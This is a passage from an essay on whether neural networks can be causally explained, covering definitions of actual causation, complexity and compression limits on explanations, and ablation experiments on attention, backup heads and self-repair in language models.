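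Computing these explanations exactly is feasible only for very small images. *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) approximates them by dividing an image into four regions and covering different combinations with a background colour. The method calculates each region's responsibility for the label, subdivides the regions that matter, and repeats. The results depend on where the dividing lines fall. If the object is in the middle of the image, for example, all four regions can come out as equally important. The program therefore averages over several random divisions.

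Chockler and Halpern assume that no pixel causally affects another, and they admit that this is generally untrue. They imagine a classifier that outputs "active" if either of two pixels is on, where switching on the first pixel turns off the second. This is another case of preemption, and they say that no current method of explanation seems to handle such connections. Their model also leaves out everything between the pixels and the label, so it can identify which parts of a photograph were sufficient for "cat" but not which units inside the network produced that label.

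### Whether the choice of variables decides the answer

A critic could object that under these definitions the answer depends on how we model the case. Suppose we describe the small network using only x1, x2 and the label. On binary inputs the label is 1 if either input is 1, so on (1, 1) each input is part of a cause and has a responsibility of 1/2. If we add a and b to the model, without changing the network or the input, x1 becomes a cause with a responsibility of 1 and x2 is no longer part of a cause.

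Halpern discusses a similar case, in which an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train would have arrived either way. If a single variable records which track the train takes, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. If one variable records whether the train is on the left track and another whether it is on the right, flipping the switch is a cause, because we can hold "on the left track" at *no* while imagining the switch unflipped. The train is then on neither track and does not arrive.

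What counts as a cause also depends on which values we permit. In the small network, b cannot be negative. If we allowed it to be −1, the score on (1, 1) would be 0, and b being 0 would become a cause of label 1.

The hardest cases involve contingencies. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies. All three versions of the definition therefore make the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, although the bodyguard only neutralised a danger he had brought about. A network could have the same structure, with p = a and a score of 1 + a − p. The score is normally 1 whatever the value of a, but if a is 1 and we hold p at 1, setting a to 0 lowers the score to 0.

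Halpern would handle the bodyguard example by excluding contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened, such as the assassin adding poison without the antidote. But it is hard to say what is normal inside a network. We might count as normal only the states that the network can reach without interference, but that would also exclude the state we used to show that a is a cause, in which x2 is 1 and both a and b are 0. x1 would still be a cause under the original definition, through the ordinary input (0, 0), but not under the modified definition.

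Halpern accepts that he cannot convincingly show that any definition of actual causation is the right one. Others have kept proposing alternatives. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares twelve new definitions and recommends one.

The objection is right that "cause" has no single agreed meaning here. This is less of a problem for explanations of networks than for explanations of train journeys, because the program already specifies the units, their equations and the values they can take. The model with only x1, x2 and the label is correct but leaves out the parts that distinguish preemption from overdetermination. Researchers have more freedom when they explain a network in terms of features, because they must decide which groups of units to treat as one variable. But two people who disagree about whether a "caused" the label can still agree on every row of the ablation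 table. Those rows give the answers to the what-if questions that Woodward expects an explanation to address.

### Knowing what to hold fixed

An unchanged output doesn't show that the altered part did nothing. In some experiments, researchers drastically changed a network's attention weights and often got the same output. Attention may have contributed nothing in those cases, or something else in the network may have been sufficient without it. The result alone doesn't show which, and it doesn't support the claim that the output had no causes.

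Finding the contingency that reveals a cause is harder. If a researcher removes a part and holds nothing else fixed, the backups compensate. If she holds every other unit fixed, in a network where each layer feeds only the next, a change to an early unit cannot reach the output. She has to hold some units fixed and leave others free, and a large network has too many combinations to try them all. She can start with the units whose activations changed when she removed the part. In the small network that is only b, but in a deep network it could be most of the units in the later layers.

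The search may therefore take too long to finish, even when a cause exists. Negative results are also hard to interpret. If the label never changes, the part may be irrelevant, or she may not yet have held the right backup fixed. A proven limit on what the part can contribute could settle which is true, as it did for the small terms in the sum.

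## Whether the number of parameters blocks an explanation

The search for what to hold fixed gets harder as a network grows. The language models that Grimsley and colleagues had in mind in 2020 had hundreds of millions of parameters. In October 2026, Mistral AI said that Mistral Large 4 had about 1 trillion. If the number of parameters prevents an explanation, that obstacle has become thousands of times larger in six years.

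People who say that a network has too many parameters to explain may mean that no procedure could compute the explanation, that computing it would take too long, or that the finished explanation would be too long to follow.

### Whether an explanation can be computed at all

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable. The problem of fully explaining a deep network might seem undecidable too.

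The number of parameters does not block an explanation of a single forward pass, because a fixed network completes each pass in a fixed number of steps. If the network has finitely many possible inputs, a program can answer questions about all of them by running the network on each one. For instance, it could check whether holding a certain unit at zero ever changes the label. The set of possible inputs is always finite on a real computer, which stores each value with limited precision.

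This method is hopeless in practice. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, each on or off, so there are 2^784 such images, or about 10^236. A computer checking a billion billion images per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them.

A language model writes by repeatedly reading the text so far, choosing the next token and adding it, and in principle it could go on forever. Suppose it has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and reads only the last 1,000 tokens of the text, which allows about 10^4,699 different stretches. At temperature zero, and with the arithmetic held fixed, each stretch determines the next one. Since there are finitely many stretches, a model that never stops must eventually repeat one, and from then on its output loops. A program could therefore, in principle, work out everything the model would ever write in response to a prompt.

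This changes if the model can save notes in a store of unlimited size and read them back, because it then need never return to an earlier state. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, prove that a network can imitate any circuit of logic gates. A network could therefore act as the control unit of a general-purpose computer, with the notes as its memory. By Turing's theorem, no procedure can then tell, for every such network and every prompt, whether the network will ever stop or write a particular word.

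That rules out a general method for predicting everything such systems will do. It doesn't rule out explaining what one of them has already done, because every word it has produced came from a finite number of forward passes. Real computers also have limited memory, so the theorem applies to them only as an idealisation.

### What the smallest explanation costs

Barceló and colleagues study how much computation it takes to explain one label in terms of the inputs. Their networks take binary inputs, give a yes-or-no label and use the same max function as the small network with units a and b. They call a set of input values a *sufficient reason* if those values guarantee the label whatever the other inputs are. When the small network's input is (1, 0), x1 = 1 is a sufficient reason for label 1. A sufficient reason is what remains when we delete inputs in Strevens's way, by leaving their values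 open.

The table gives their results for three kinds of system. A perceptron is a network with no hidden layers, so it only adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | Network with hidden layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can changing at most k inputs change the label? | P | P | NP-complete |
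| Is this set of input values a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k values? | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give label 1? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

The entries are complexity classes, which group problems by how the work grows with the size of the problem:

- **P** contains the problems that a program can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists usually count these as tractable.
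- **NP** contains the problems where a program can quickly check a proposed "yes". If someone claims that changing certain pixels changes the label, one forward pass settles it. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any of them, and most experts think that none exists.
- **coNP** is the reverse, where a program can quickly check a proposed "no". A single image that keeps the chosen pixels but gets a different label proves that those pixels were not sufficient.
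- **Σ₂ᵖ** contains the problems that would be in NP if we could get the answer to any NP problem instantly. Finding a small sufficient reason has this form, because we must find a set of inputs for which *every* way of filling in the rest gives the same label.
- **#P** contains counting problems, such as how many solutions an NP problem has.

With 784 pixels, about 10^22 sets of ten pixels are possible reasons, and each leaves 2^774 images to check. For a perceptron, we can instead rank the inputs by how strongly they support the label, keep the top k, and check whether the rest could outweigh them. We explained the sum with 1,000 terms in much the same way.

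Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people usually regard as the most transparent models. But someone can read off the path that led to a tree's decision without knowing whether a shorter reason exists, so this kind of hardness doesn't rule out an explanation that anyone can follow. Perceptrons do better than trees on one question and worse on another, and Barceló and colleagues accept that their ranking of models depends on which questions we ask.

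Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask similar questions about a network's internal units. A *sufficient circuit* is a set of units that gives the same output as the whole network when the other units are removed. Finding one below a given size is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit must match the network on every input. For a single input, finding small sets of units whose ablation changes the output is also NP-complete, as is the corresponding problem for activation patching.

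A hard problem sometimes becomes manageable when one feature of it stays small, because only that feature makes the computing time grow explosively. Adolfi and colleagues find that keeping the network shallow does not make the search for a circuit manageable, and that accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest, or a method that is right only most of the time, does not either.

Some of their results are more encouraging. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network has backups for a group of units, so that its output would stay the same if any few of them were removed. The computing time grows steeply with the size of the group but not with the size of the network, so she can test a small group inside a large network.

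There is also a fast method for finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one unit known to be indispensable to it. For example, one could delete units one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit is sufficient, and the restored unit is indispensable to it. But the circuit may still contain many units that do nothing.

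### What worst-case results leave open

These worst-case results show that, if the usual assumptions are right, no fast method works on *every* network. To prove this, Barceló and colleagues convert other hard problems into networks, so that anyone who could quickly explain the network could also quickly solve the original problem. One of these problems is to pick a few points on a diagram of points and lines so that every line has at least one end at a chosen point. A method could fail on networks built this way and still work well on a mammogram classifier.

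NP-complete problems are also sometimes manageable in practice. The best-known one, satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Programs often solve it well enough to be useful. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using these programs to search for a circuit on a single input, by translating the search into a satisfiability problem. They don't think this works for circuits that have to match the network on every input, because that problem is in a harder class.

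They doubt that trained networks are much easier than the worst case, and point out that existing methods often find circuits that contain unnecessary units or fail on new inputs. We would expect these failures if the problem were hard, but also if the methods were not very good yet, so the evidence seems weak either way.

The results also concern the *smallest* explanation, while the reply based on relevant factors asked only for one with nothing superfluous. Strevens's deletions produce such an explanation for input values. An image with 784 pixels needs at most 784 checks that the remaining values are still sufficient, although each check is coNP-complete. For circuits, one round of deletions is not enough, because removing a second unit can undo the damage from removing the first. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether a fast method exists for finding a sufficient circuit, of any size,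 with nothing superfluous.

### Computing every actual cause

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) shows how far an exact search can currently go. The paper aims to find every minimal actual cause of a network's output under Halpern's modified definition. The network's inputs are yes-or-no facts that may affect one another, and a given set of structural equations describes how.

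In their running example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, where 0.5 or above counts as high risk. The applicant has high income, high expenses, negative cashflow and no guarantor. High expenses are one cause, because changing this fact lowers the score to 0.41. Negative cashflow is also a cause, but only if the applicant's "unsecured exposure" stays at its actual value.

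Each of n variables can be part of the proposed cause, held at its actual value, or left to follow its equation, so there are about 3^n combinations. For 28 variables this is about 2.3 × 10^13. The program calculates limits on the score for a large group of combinations at once, so it doesn't have to try them one by one. If the score is high enough across the whole group, the program discards the group. If the score is too low across the whole group, the program has found a cause. Otherwise it splits the group in two and repeats the process.

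Each run had a three-minute limit. The program finished all nine runs with 28 variables, taking a median of 34.5 seconds. It ran out of time on a third of the runs with 30 variables and on all of those with 34. A brute-force search could handle only 20 variables.

With ten variables, increasing the number of hidden units from 96 to 8,160 had little effect on the running time. This counts against the idea that the number of parameters is itself the obstacle. But the causal model contained only the inputs, and treated the network as a single step from inputs to score. If all 8,160 hidden units were variables too, there would be more than 10^3,800 combinations. The result is therefore much more encouraging for explaining which facts about an applicant mattered than for identifying every cause inside the network.

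A complete list of causes can also be long. Strobel and colleagues applied the program to a network that flags which American households on food assistance to check for errors in their benefits. The median flagged household had 23 minimal causes. Ignoring the connections between inputs raised this to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found that way were spurious.

### Most functions have no short description

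Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures the length of an explanation by Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes a function. Most functions have no short program because there are far fewer short programs than functions.

A function that gives a yes or no for each combination of 20 binary inputs can be written as a table of 1,048,576 one-bit entries, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. There are 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of at most k bits, so fewer than 2^1,048,567 programs are at least ten bits shorter than the table. These can describe fewer than one in 512 of the functions, and the rest have no program even ten bits shorter than the table.

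Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable in general. A procedure for finding the shortest program would have to determine which candidates eventually stop, and Turing showed that no procedure can do this in every case. So the claim that explanations cannot be computed is partly true. But someone who has found a short explanation can use it without knowing whether a shorter one exists.

A trained network computes a function that has a far shorter description than a typical function does. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 16 trillion bits, which fit on an ordinary disk. A table for a yes-or-no function of a 784-pixel black-and-white image needs about 10^236 bits, and almost no such function has a much shorter description, so no network that anyone could store computes a typical one.

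This doesn't settle whether the network has a description much shorter than its list of parameters. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that networks which do well on new data must have learned regularities in the world. A system with regularities can be described more briefly than by listing observations of it. For example, an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce the path of an ideal pendulum, while random noise has no such summary. A network trained on randomised data may memorise it but has nothing general to learn.

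Their argument makes it likely that trained networks contain some compressible structure, but it doesn't establish how much. Pruning experiments give a rough idea. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, notes that researchers can sometimes remove 19 out of 20 parameters with only a small drop in performance. But the pruned network only approximates the original, and a network that began with a million parameters would still have 50,000.

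Language models may also have learned many facts that no general rule could replace. A model that can name thousands of capital cities, composers and chemical compounds has to store that information somehow, and a complete account of its behaviour would have to include it. That account would probably be very long. An encyclopaedia is also very long, but readers can still understand it because they can look up one entry without reading the rest.

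A short description may explain very little. "Run this training program on these examples with this random seed" could be shorter than the list of weights if the dataset is small, and it would determine every weight. But we couldn't learn from it how the network distinguishes cats from dogs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about compressed files, which are shorter than the originals but not obviously easier to understand. They conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

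### Two impossibility claims based on compression

Rao defines an explanation as a second function that approximates the network and is simple enough for people to interpret. He uses Kolmogorov complexity to prove that any explanation significantly simpler than the network must differ from it on some inputs. A perfect explanation must be at least as long as the shortest program that behaves exactly like the network.

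The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that a network with many parameters needs a long description. It rules out only descriptions shorter than the network's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of its shortest complete description and can be far smaller than its number of parameters. For example, a network might add up a million binary inputs, each with a weight of 1, and give label 1 if the total exceeds 500,000. It has a million weights, but "label 1 if more than half the inputs are 1" describes it perfectly.

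Rao's result is also about matching the network on *all* inputs. Explaining one label is a different task, and he says that explanations restricted to a region of inputs can be much simpler. He also shows that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, for functions whose output cannot change too abruptly. This must be a claim about the hardest functions of that kind. Another of his theorems implies that, for an existing network, the size of its file limits how long the explanation needs to be.

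Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues more broadly that for some decisions of a superintelligent system, no explanation could be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He accepts that simple systems, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, are explainable.

His example is a network that approves mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. He says that listing all the facts and weights would not be useful, and that mentioning only the top two would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed. But as with the sum of 1,000 terms, factors that contribute to a score may be unable to change the decision, and a short explanation can then be completely accurate. We can't tell from the number of facts whether that is true of this network.

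His general argument is that explaining a decision amounts to compressing it without losing relevant information. We could encode the decision, with the model and data behind it, as one large integer, and some integers cannot be compressed. But this does not show that the integers produced by real decisions are among them. An incompressible description can also still be comprehensible. For example, a random ten-digit telephone number has no useful shorter form, but people can read it without difficulty.

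Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has finitely many states, so it could never fully understand a mind with many more. This argument would also rule out understanding things that we do understand. A calculator that adds ten-digit numbers can receive about 10^20 different pairs, far more than anyone could consider one by one, and we still understand addition.

His example of a chess program is more persuasive. The program might explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. Such proofs can be arbitrarily long, and some good moves may have no proof that a person could follow. I think this is a real possibility for very capable systems. But it only limits our ability to explain why the move was *good*. The program's calculations explain why it *chose* the move, whether or not the move was good.

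### Whether size makes a network opaque

Søgaard tests the role of size more directly. He calls a network *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say in general why it gives its outputs. To find out what makes a network opaque, he starts with a small model that everyone regards as transparent, such as a short decision tree, and adds the properties of deep networks one at a time.

Most of the features usually blamed for making neural networks opaque do not make them so. Many transparent models also use continuous numbers. The max function is no harder to follow than a tax that applies only above a certain income. Hidden units have no obvious meaning, but they combine several quantities into one, as scientists do when they multiply volume by density to get mass. However, a decision tree with millions of nested conditions would be opaque to anyone, and Søgaard concludes that size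 is sufficient for inference-opacity. He also tentatively suggests that no small models are inference-opaque.

The network that counts a million votes is a counterexample to the first of these conclusions. An expert who inspected it would see that all the weights were equal, and could say exactly why it gave any particular output. Søgaard's giant decision tree is opaque because it has millions of *different* conditions and no pattern that would let us shorten them. He comes close to saying this when he notes that smaller models can often summarise the behaviour of very large ones.

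A small network can also have very complicated behaviour. Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1 and 30 layers of two units each. Every layer applies the same rule, where x is the value it receives:

next x = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5).

The result rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0.5 to 1. The label is 1 if the final value is above 0.5. This network needs fewer than 200 parameters, but as the input increases from 0 to 1, the label switches more than a billion times. A decision tree with the same behaviour would need more than a billion branches.

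Yet there is a short explanation. If we write the input in binary, the label is 1 when the 30th and 31st digits after the point differ, except exactly at the switching points. An expert might not notice this at first glance, so the example is some evidence against Søgaard's suggestion that small models are never opaque. It also shows that we can't infer how long the explanation has to be from either the number of parameters or the number of cases.

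Size matters even less to the question of why training produced a particular set of parameters. Søgaard finds that this is hard to answer because networks are trained on small batches of data, and the order of the batches affects the result. Even a network with only two parameters can be opaque in this sense if nobody recorded the order.

A gas is a famous case of a huge system with a short explanation. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, or 25 billion for every parameter in a trillion-parameter network. By Boyle's law, halving the volume at the same temperature doubles the pressure, and we can explain this without knowing where any particular molecule is. The pressure comes from molecules hitting the walls, and in half the space they hit each square centimetre twice as often. Because there are so many molecules, their individual differences almost entirely cancel out. If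 they moved independently, the number in any fixed half of the litre would typically vary by only about one part in 100 billion.

The gas law can explain pressure with a few variables because pressure is an aggregate, and because replacing one nitrogen molecule with another doesn't affect it. Those variables would not explain why one molecule hit the wall at a particular moment. The weights of a trained network are generally not interchangeable in this way, and swapping two of them can change the label the network gives an input. Swapping two whole units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output the same, but this only renames the parts.

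The gas example therefore shows that a system with a vast number of parts can still have a short, true explanation, but it gives no reason to expect that a few variables will summarise a language model.

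## Experiments in which changing a part leaves the output the same

Grimsley and colleagues argued that deep networks resist causal explanation, relying on 2019 experiments with small text classifiers in which large changes to one component often didn't change the answer. Researchers have since found the same result in language models with billions of parameters. Further interventions can often show whether the component did nothing, whether something else was enough to produce the answer without it, or whether a later part compensated for the change.

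### What attention weights do

The classifiers from 2019 worked in three steps. An encoder turned each word of the text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention mechanism then gave each word a weight between 0 and 1, with all the weights adding up to 1, and took a weighted average of the vectors:

h = α1·h1 + α2·h2 + … + αT·hT.

Here h1 to hT are the vectors of the T words, and α1 to αT are their weights. An output layer then turned the average h into a label. A word with a weight close to 1 largely determines the average, which is why the weights looked like explanations.

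In most of these experiments the encoder was a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and carries a summary from word to word. The vector for "was" can therefore contain information about "waste", three words away.

Suppose, for example, that a hostile film review has three words, and the output layer would give their vectors scores of −5, −4.5 and −4. The label is "negative" if the weighted average of these scores is below zero. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and the highest value, so no choice of weights can raise it above −4 and change the label. Replacing all three vectors with vectors from a favourable review would change it.

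### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained networks with attention to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital records, to answer questions about a text, and to judge how one sentence bears on another. They then changed the attention weights in two ways, each time keeping the encoder's vectors fixed and recomputing only the output. First, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each input and recorded the median change in the output. Second, they searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (or 0.05 for question answering).

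Jain and Wallace's main example is a negative film review in which the word "waste" had a high weight. The network's output was 0.01, where 0 is fully negative and 1 fully positive. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. In their search, they also found weights that emphasised "was" and still gave 0.01. To compare two sets of weights, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and at most 0.69. For many inputs in their datasets, they found adversarial weights whose divergence from the original weights was near that maximum.

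One of the exceptions was a network that detected diabetes from hospital records. When it had classified a patient as diabetic, changing the weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such a record are decisive, so the output falls if those words lose their weight. In the arithmetic above, the weights affect the output when the vectors have very different scores, as they do in these records.

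Jain and Wallace wrote that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the negative label. But both can be if each word's vector is sufficient for that label, just as two inputs can each be sufficient for label 1. Jain and Wallace partly concede this when they allow that the weights might identify sufficient reasons that are not the only ones.

Other measurements in the same paper suggest that the encoder is the reason attention weights are weakly related to the output. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each word. For film reviews, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.37 with the recurrent encoder and about 0.65 with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also deleted words from the input one at a time and measured how much the output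 changed. This test assumes that the output depends on the words, even though it can stay the same when the attention weights change.

### Setting weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights rather than rearranging them. They trained networks to sort questions by topic and to predict review ratings, with five or ten possible labels. Some of these networks combine the words of each sentence into one vector, then apply attention to the sentences. Serrano and Smith set the largest sentence weight to zero, scaled up the others to sum to 1, and reran the output layer. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen sentence.

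For 84% to 90% of the test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the label. This surprised Serrano and Smith, because these networks usually spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer. They suggest that the evidence was often spread across the document. For example, if someone asks about football in three sentences, any one of them is enough to show that the question is about sport.

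To test this, they removed vectors in groups, starting with the one that had the largest attention weight and continuing down the list until the label changed. They could not try every group, so they compared the attention order with a random order and two orders based on gradients. In ten of the 16 networks that had an encoder, removing vectors in the gradient order changed the label after fewer removals than the attention order did for more than half of the documents. The attention order was still better than a random order in many cases, so the weights contained some information about which vectors mattered.

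Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of a recurrent encoder's vectors before the label changed. In some of their tests, at least half the documents kept their label until almost all the vectors were gone. The label changed much sooner when the encoder could combine each word only with its close neighbours, and sooner still with no encoder. This fits the idea that a recurrent encoder copies the decisive information into the vectors of many words.

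In these documents, then, the label depended on what went into the average. Removing one item at a time could not reveal this, but removing groups of items did. The group removals did not test the rest of the network, because Serrano and Smith deliberately isolated the final attention layer from everything before it.

### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them, and had found separate alternative weights for each input without showing that any one network would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests on the binary classification tasks.

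Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained networks whose attention weights were always equal. On the two news tasks, this barely lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They set both tasks aside because they argued that attention cannot explain much if the network doesn't need it. But the test shows only that a network can learn these tasks without variable weights. A network that has learned to use variable weights might still depend on them.

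For the second test, they trained the same network eight times from different random starting values to see how much the weights vary anyway. The weights stayed similar on short extracts from film reviews, so very different adversarial weights would be surprising there. The weights already varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for that group less impressive.

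The third test used a simpler network that sees each word without its context. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave this network fixed weights from elsewhere and trained the rest. If the weights from the original network were arbitrary, they should not have helped. The table gives the F1 scores, including those for adversarial weights from the fourth test.

| Task | Original network, learned weights | Original network, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
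| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film review extracts | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original network's attention weights helped the simple network on every task, most of all on diabetes. They were also better than the weights the simple network learned for itself. So attention weights contain some information about which words are useful evidence. But their usefulness to the simple network doesn't show that they affect the original network's output, which only interventions on the original network can establish.

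In their fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter addressed their own objection by training a whole new network, the adversary, to give nearly the same outputs as the original while using different weights on all inputs. This worked on the four remaining tasks, where the weights differed by an average of at least 0.4 on the scale that ends at 0.69, while the outputs differed by an average of between 0.014 and 0.036. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this supports the claim that the weights are easy to manipulate, though they found that Jain and Wallace's method had exaggerated how easy it is.

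They also point out that the adversaries' weights were usually poor guides for the simple network (last column). This comparison is slightly biased against the adversaries, because the weights came from versions trained to differ more strongly from the original. On diabetes, that version's own F1 score had already fallen to 0.690.

An adversary is a different network, with different parameters. It shows that two networks can produce the same labels in different ways. This does not undermine causal explanation, because each network's outputs still have causes, and we can find them by intervening on that network.

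The result may also be limited to simple tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that adversaries trained for question answering and for judging the relation between two sentences failed to produce different weights. When a task has only two labels, the network reduces the whole text to one number, and many different weighted averages of a hundred vectors can give the same number. Fewer weightings give the same output when the network has to pick out one name from an article.

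*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models sometimes use a word they were told not to use, found the reverse pattern, in which attention stayed nearly the same while the output changed. In the conditions where most failures occurred, the average attention weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and the weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper cautions that attention weights show where information can flow, but do not directly show what the model uses. The study observed the weights without intervening on them, but its results are a further reason not to treat attention weights as the whole cause of an output.

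In the 2019 experiments, researchers changed the weights in an average but not the values being averaged. For some inputs, the output did not depend on the weights, so a true explanation of that output can leave them out.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Language models since GPT-2 have used a design called the transformer, which has many attention layers. Each attention layer contains several heads, which calculate their own weights and copy information from earlier words to later ones. Blocks of ordinary units called MLPs sit between the attention layers and process each word position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The model converts the final total into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

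In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Across more than 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

Three heads in the late layers produce much of the answer by giving a high weight to the name that occurs only once and copying it to the output. Wang and colleagues called them name movers. Ablating them did less damage than would be expected if they caused the answer, because other heads that normally do not copy the name, which Wang and colleagues called backup name movers, began to do so.

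This is preemption in a real language model, with the same structure as the small network in which unit b takes over when we set a to 0. In an ordinary run, the name movers produce the answer and the backups stay idle.

To measure what each name mover contributes when backup heads can't compensate, Wang and colleagues used a form of activation patching they call path patching. They replaced all the names in the original sentence with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". Then they took one head's output from this sentence and put it into the run on the original, but only along the direct route to the final scores. All the other heads kept their original activations, so none could compensate. Patching each name mover this way had a large effect. Patching two other heads had the opposite effect, increasing the model's preference for the right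 name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a larger model with 7 billion parameters, built to the design of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it prompts that require a known fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on a different prompt, repeated this with 15 other prompts, and averaged the results.

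They measured each layer's direct effect, which is what it adds to the score of the top token with later layers held fixed, and its total effect, which is how much that score drops when the layer is ablated and later layers are free to respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect removing a layer that directly adds 3 points to lower the score by at least 3, because later layers that rely on it should be disrupted too.

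McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to changes in later layers. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and layer 20 then added much more to the score than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The compensation was only partial, so the model usually still performed worse.

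Several late MLPs made up some of the loss in another way. They normally lower the score of the top token, and after the ablation they lowered it by less. Suppose an attention layer adds 4 points to a score and a later MLP subtracts half of that, for a net gain of 2. If we remove the attention layer, the score falls by only 2 points, because the MLP has nothing left to subtract. This can happen without a backup, as long as a later part's output depends on the earlier part.

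A contribution can also disappear more simply, without any other part changing its behaviour. Before a transformer calculates its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Suppose the evidence for "baseball" is 5 and the overall size is 10, giving a score of 0.5. If we remove a part that supplied 1 unit of the evidence, and this also reduces the overall size to 8, the new score is 4 divided by 8, which is still 0.5. McGrath and colleagues held the divisor at its original value so that this would not distort their measure of direct effects.

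It is unclear why training produces this compensation. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would favor networks with backups, but it cannot be necessary because McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it. They called their individual examples "largely anecdotal" and then tested all layers on the full set of prompts. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), also reported that later parts compensate when attention heads are ablated.

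### Corrections in ordinary runs

In all these examples, the model compensated after someone had interfered with it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, studied neighbouring layers without interfering. They recorded what each layer added to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text and compared the directions of these additions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

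In five of the seven families of models they studied, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. This was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. The average similarity between neighbouring layers' additions was about −0.2. If two additions have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. Even a similarity below −0.1 would almost never occur between two random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, the size used in the main model.

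The pattern was absent early in training and appeared later, so the models learned it. In the directions where a layer had written most, the next layer most often canceled the addition completely, but it reinforced the addition in some other directions. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds features for several interpretations and the next removes the wrong ones. When a model processes the "202" at the end of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. They haven't tested this hypothesis.

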